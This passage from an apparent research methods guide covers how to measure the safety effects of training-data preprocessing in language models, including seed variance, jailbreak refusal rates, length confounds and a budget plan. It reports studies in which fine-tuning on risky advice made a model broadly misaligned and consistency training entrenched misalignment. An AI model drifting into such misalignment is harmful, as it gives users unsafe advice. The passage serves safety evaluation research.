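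$$\frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 87 prompts, five replies each and a correlation of 0.6, the 435 replies are worth only about 128 independent ones.

Sampling several replies to each prompt still makes the measurement for that prompt more accurate. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that sampling again at a temperature of 1.0, a common setting for randomness in replies, flipped the safety result 19.4% of the time on average, compared with 7.8% at a temperature of 0. The paper recommends at least three replies per prompt.

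### Why more prompts cannot replace training seeds

More prompts give a better measurement of one trained model. A claim about a preprocessing choice concerns all the models that the choice might produce. If a team trains $R$ models per condition and tests each on $n$ different prompts, the variance of the average violation rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Rn}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between training runs. More prompts shrink only the second term.

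Chang and colleagues provide the best measurement of $\sigma$. They pretrained three 1-billion-parameter models on each of 25 datasets, then gave every model the same safety training with two different seeds, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. This made sampling error tiny, yet a single model's average non-refusal rate typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.44 percentage points. When they compared two datasets using one model from each, the ranking was the reverse of the one given by the six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons.

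With $\sigma$ at 3.44 points and a violation rate of 7.5%, testing one model on 435 prompts gives a standard error of 3.7 points. Unlimited prompts would lower it only to 3.4, whereas testing five models on 435 prompts each would lower it to 1.6.

A team that fine-tunes a single base model should see less variation, because the 3.44 points include differences between pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues attribute 32% of the variance in how often models fail to refuse to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 2.1 points for the seed alone. Adding the sampling error from 435 prompts gives about 2.45. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of seeds per condition needed to detect a difference $\Delta$. With 80% power and a difference of 5 points, it gives

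$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 2.45}{5}\right)^2 \approx 3.8$$

The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when there are so few, so five seeds per condition would be safer, for a total of 20 runs in the factorial. Each choice's effect is then estimated by comparing ten runs with the other ten. The standard error of the interaction is twice that of each choice's effect, so the experiment would detect only a large interaction.

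These are planning figures. The average non-refusal rate was 53% according to Chang and colleagues' judge, and rates near 5% may vary less. Other measures vary more. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration with three seeds, accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider spread than any effect of data or training method they had measured. Three runs are too few to estimate the variation well, so the 95% interval for the standard deviation was wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

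Other safety studies confirm that seeds matter, though they matter less when the effect is large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same harmless data. In the most extreme case, the share of 440 unsafe requests that it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and found that the standard deviation of an effect was often larger than its average. The effect was much larger than the variation between seeds in *Contextual Candour* (2026), which trained models to limit what they disclose. Leak rates ranged from 4.55% to 7.31% across three seeds, and removing the part of the reward that penalised leaks raised the rate to about 32%. An effect of 26 points is obvious with three seeds, as was the 17-point effect of the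 safety prompt in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, but a 5-point effect would not be.

A stable score on an ordinary benchmark doesn't show that safety results are stable too. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which studies speech recognition, found that six seeds differed by 0.04 points in error rate on familiar material and by 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. Confidence intervals can also give false reassurance if they leave out variation between training runs. Domingues and colleagues caution that their intervals leave it out, because they used one seed per model and dataset and calculated the intervals by resampling test items.

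Using the same seeds in every condition is sensible because it keeps the data in the same order, but it doesn't remove all the randomness. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its original seed, tiny differences in the processors' arithmetic produced a different model. After the same safety training, which prompts got past refusal correlated at about 0.84 between the original and repeated runs, compared with 0.81 between runs with different seeds and 0.98 between two fine-tuned copies of one run. A claim about packing in pretraining therefore needs several pretraining runs, which take a lot of compute even for small models. One pretraining run took about 745 GPU-hours, compared with about 30 for post-training, so all 20 runs of the factorial would take less compute than one pretraining run at that size.

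### Response length and other surface differences

Running more seeds doesn't help if the conditions differ in something besides the choice being tested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice did not misalign it.

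They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they controlled for this by matching the lengths, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model, so their original conclusion that a little safe data gives lasting protection no longer held. According to the abstract, the rapid realignment also largely disappeared, although a figure caption still describes realignment soon after the lengths were matched. The test had only eight questions, with 50 replies to each, so the size of the length effect is uncertain.

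Preprocessing can easily change the length of a model's replies, for example by cutting off the ends of answers in the training data. A shorter reply to a harmful request may contain fewer specifics for a judge to penalise, so the model could appear safer without refusing more often.

Dividing a score by length does not reliably correct for length. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried this with measures of repetitive reasoning and found that the results still mostly reflected length. They now redefine or drop any behavioural measure whose correlation with length is 0.6 or more, which removed three of their original seven. It is better to hold length constant by design. The factorial does this in training, because all four conditions learn from the same answers.

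For testing, Nadaf compares the probabilities of prepared answers instead of judging the model's own replies. Each prompt $q_i$ has a misaligned answer $a_i^+$ and an aligned answer $a_i^-$ of similar length, and the measure is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log p(a_i^+ \mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^- \mid q_i)\big]$$

A rise means that the model has shifted towards the misaligned answers. This measure can detect changes too small to affect a violation rate, but a shift in probabilities doesn't always appear in what a model writes, so the measure should supplement judged replies. The team should set the same length limit for those replies in every condition and report their average length.

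The answer format can be just as misleading. All 12 of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuned models seemed to have lost 3.0 points in common sense. When the researchers asked for only the answer's letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Repeating the original test with more seeds would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### What to do first on a small budget

1. Decode about fifty finished sequences and compare the training and deployed token streams. This takes hours rather than days, and there is direct evidence that template mismatches affect refusal.
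2. Count lost system prompts, labels and end marks for each type of example. One script can do this for the whole dataset.
3. Run the leak test if the pipeline uses a document mask. For models with linear attention or Mamba layers, this should come first, because their masks are especially easy to get wrong.
4. Measure loss shares whenever packing or the averaging rule changes.
5. Retrain the current configuration with a different seed before comparing it with anything else. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that one additional run of this kind invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.
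6. If there is money for ten fine-tuning runs, keep the document mask on and compare training with and without the system prompt in truncated conversations, using five seeds for each. The full factorial is worth its cost mainly for a team that has a reason to train without a mask.
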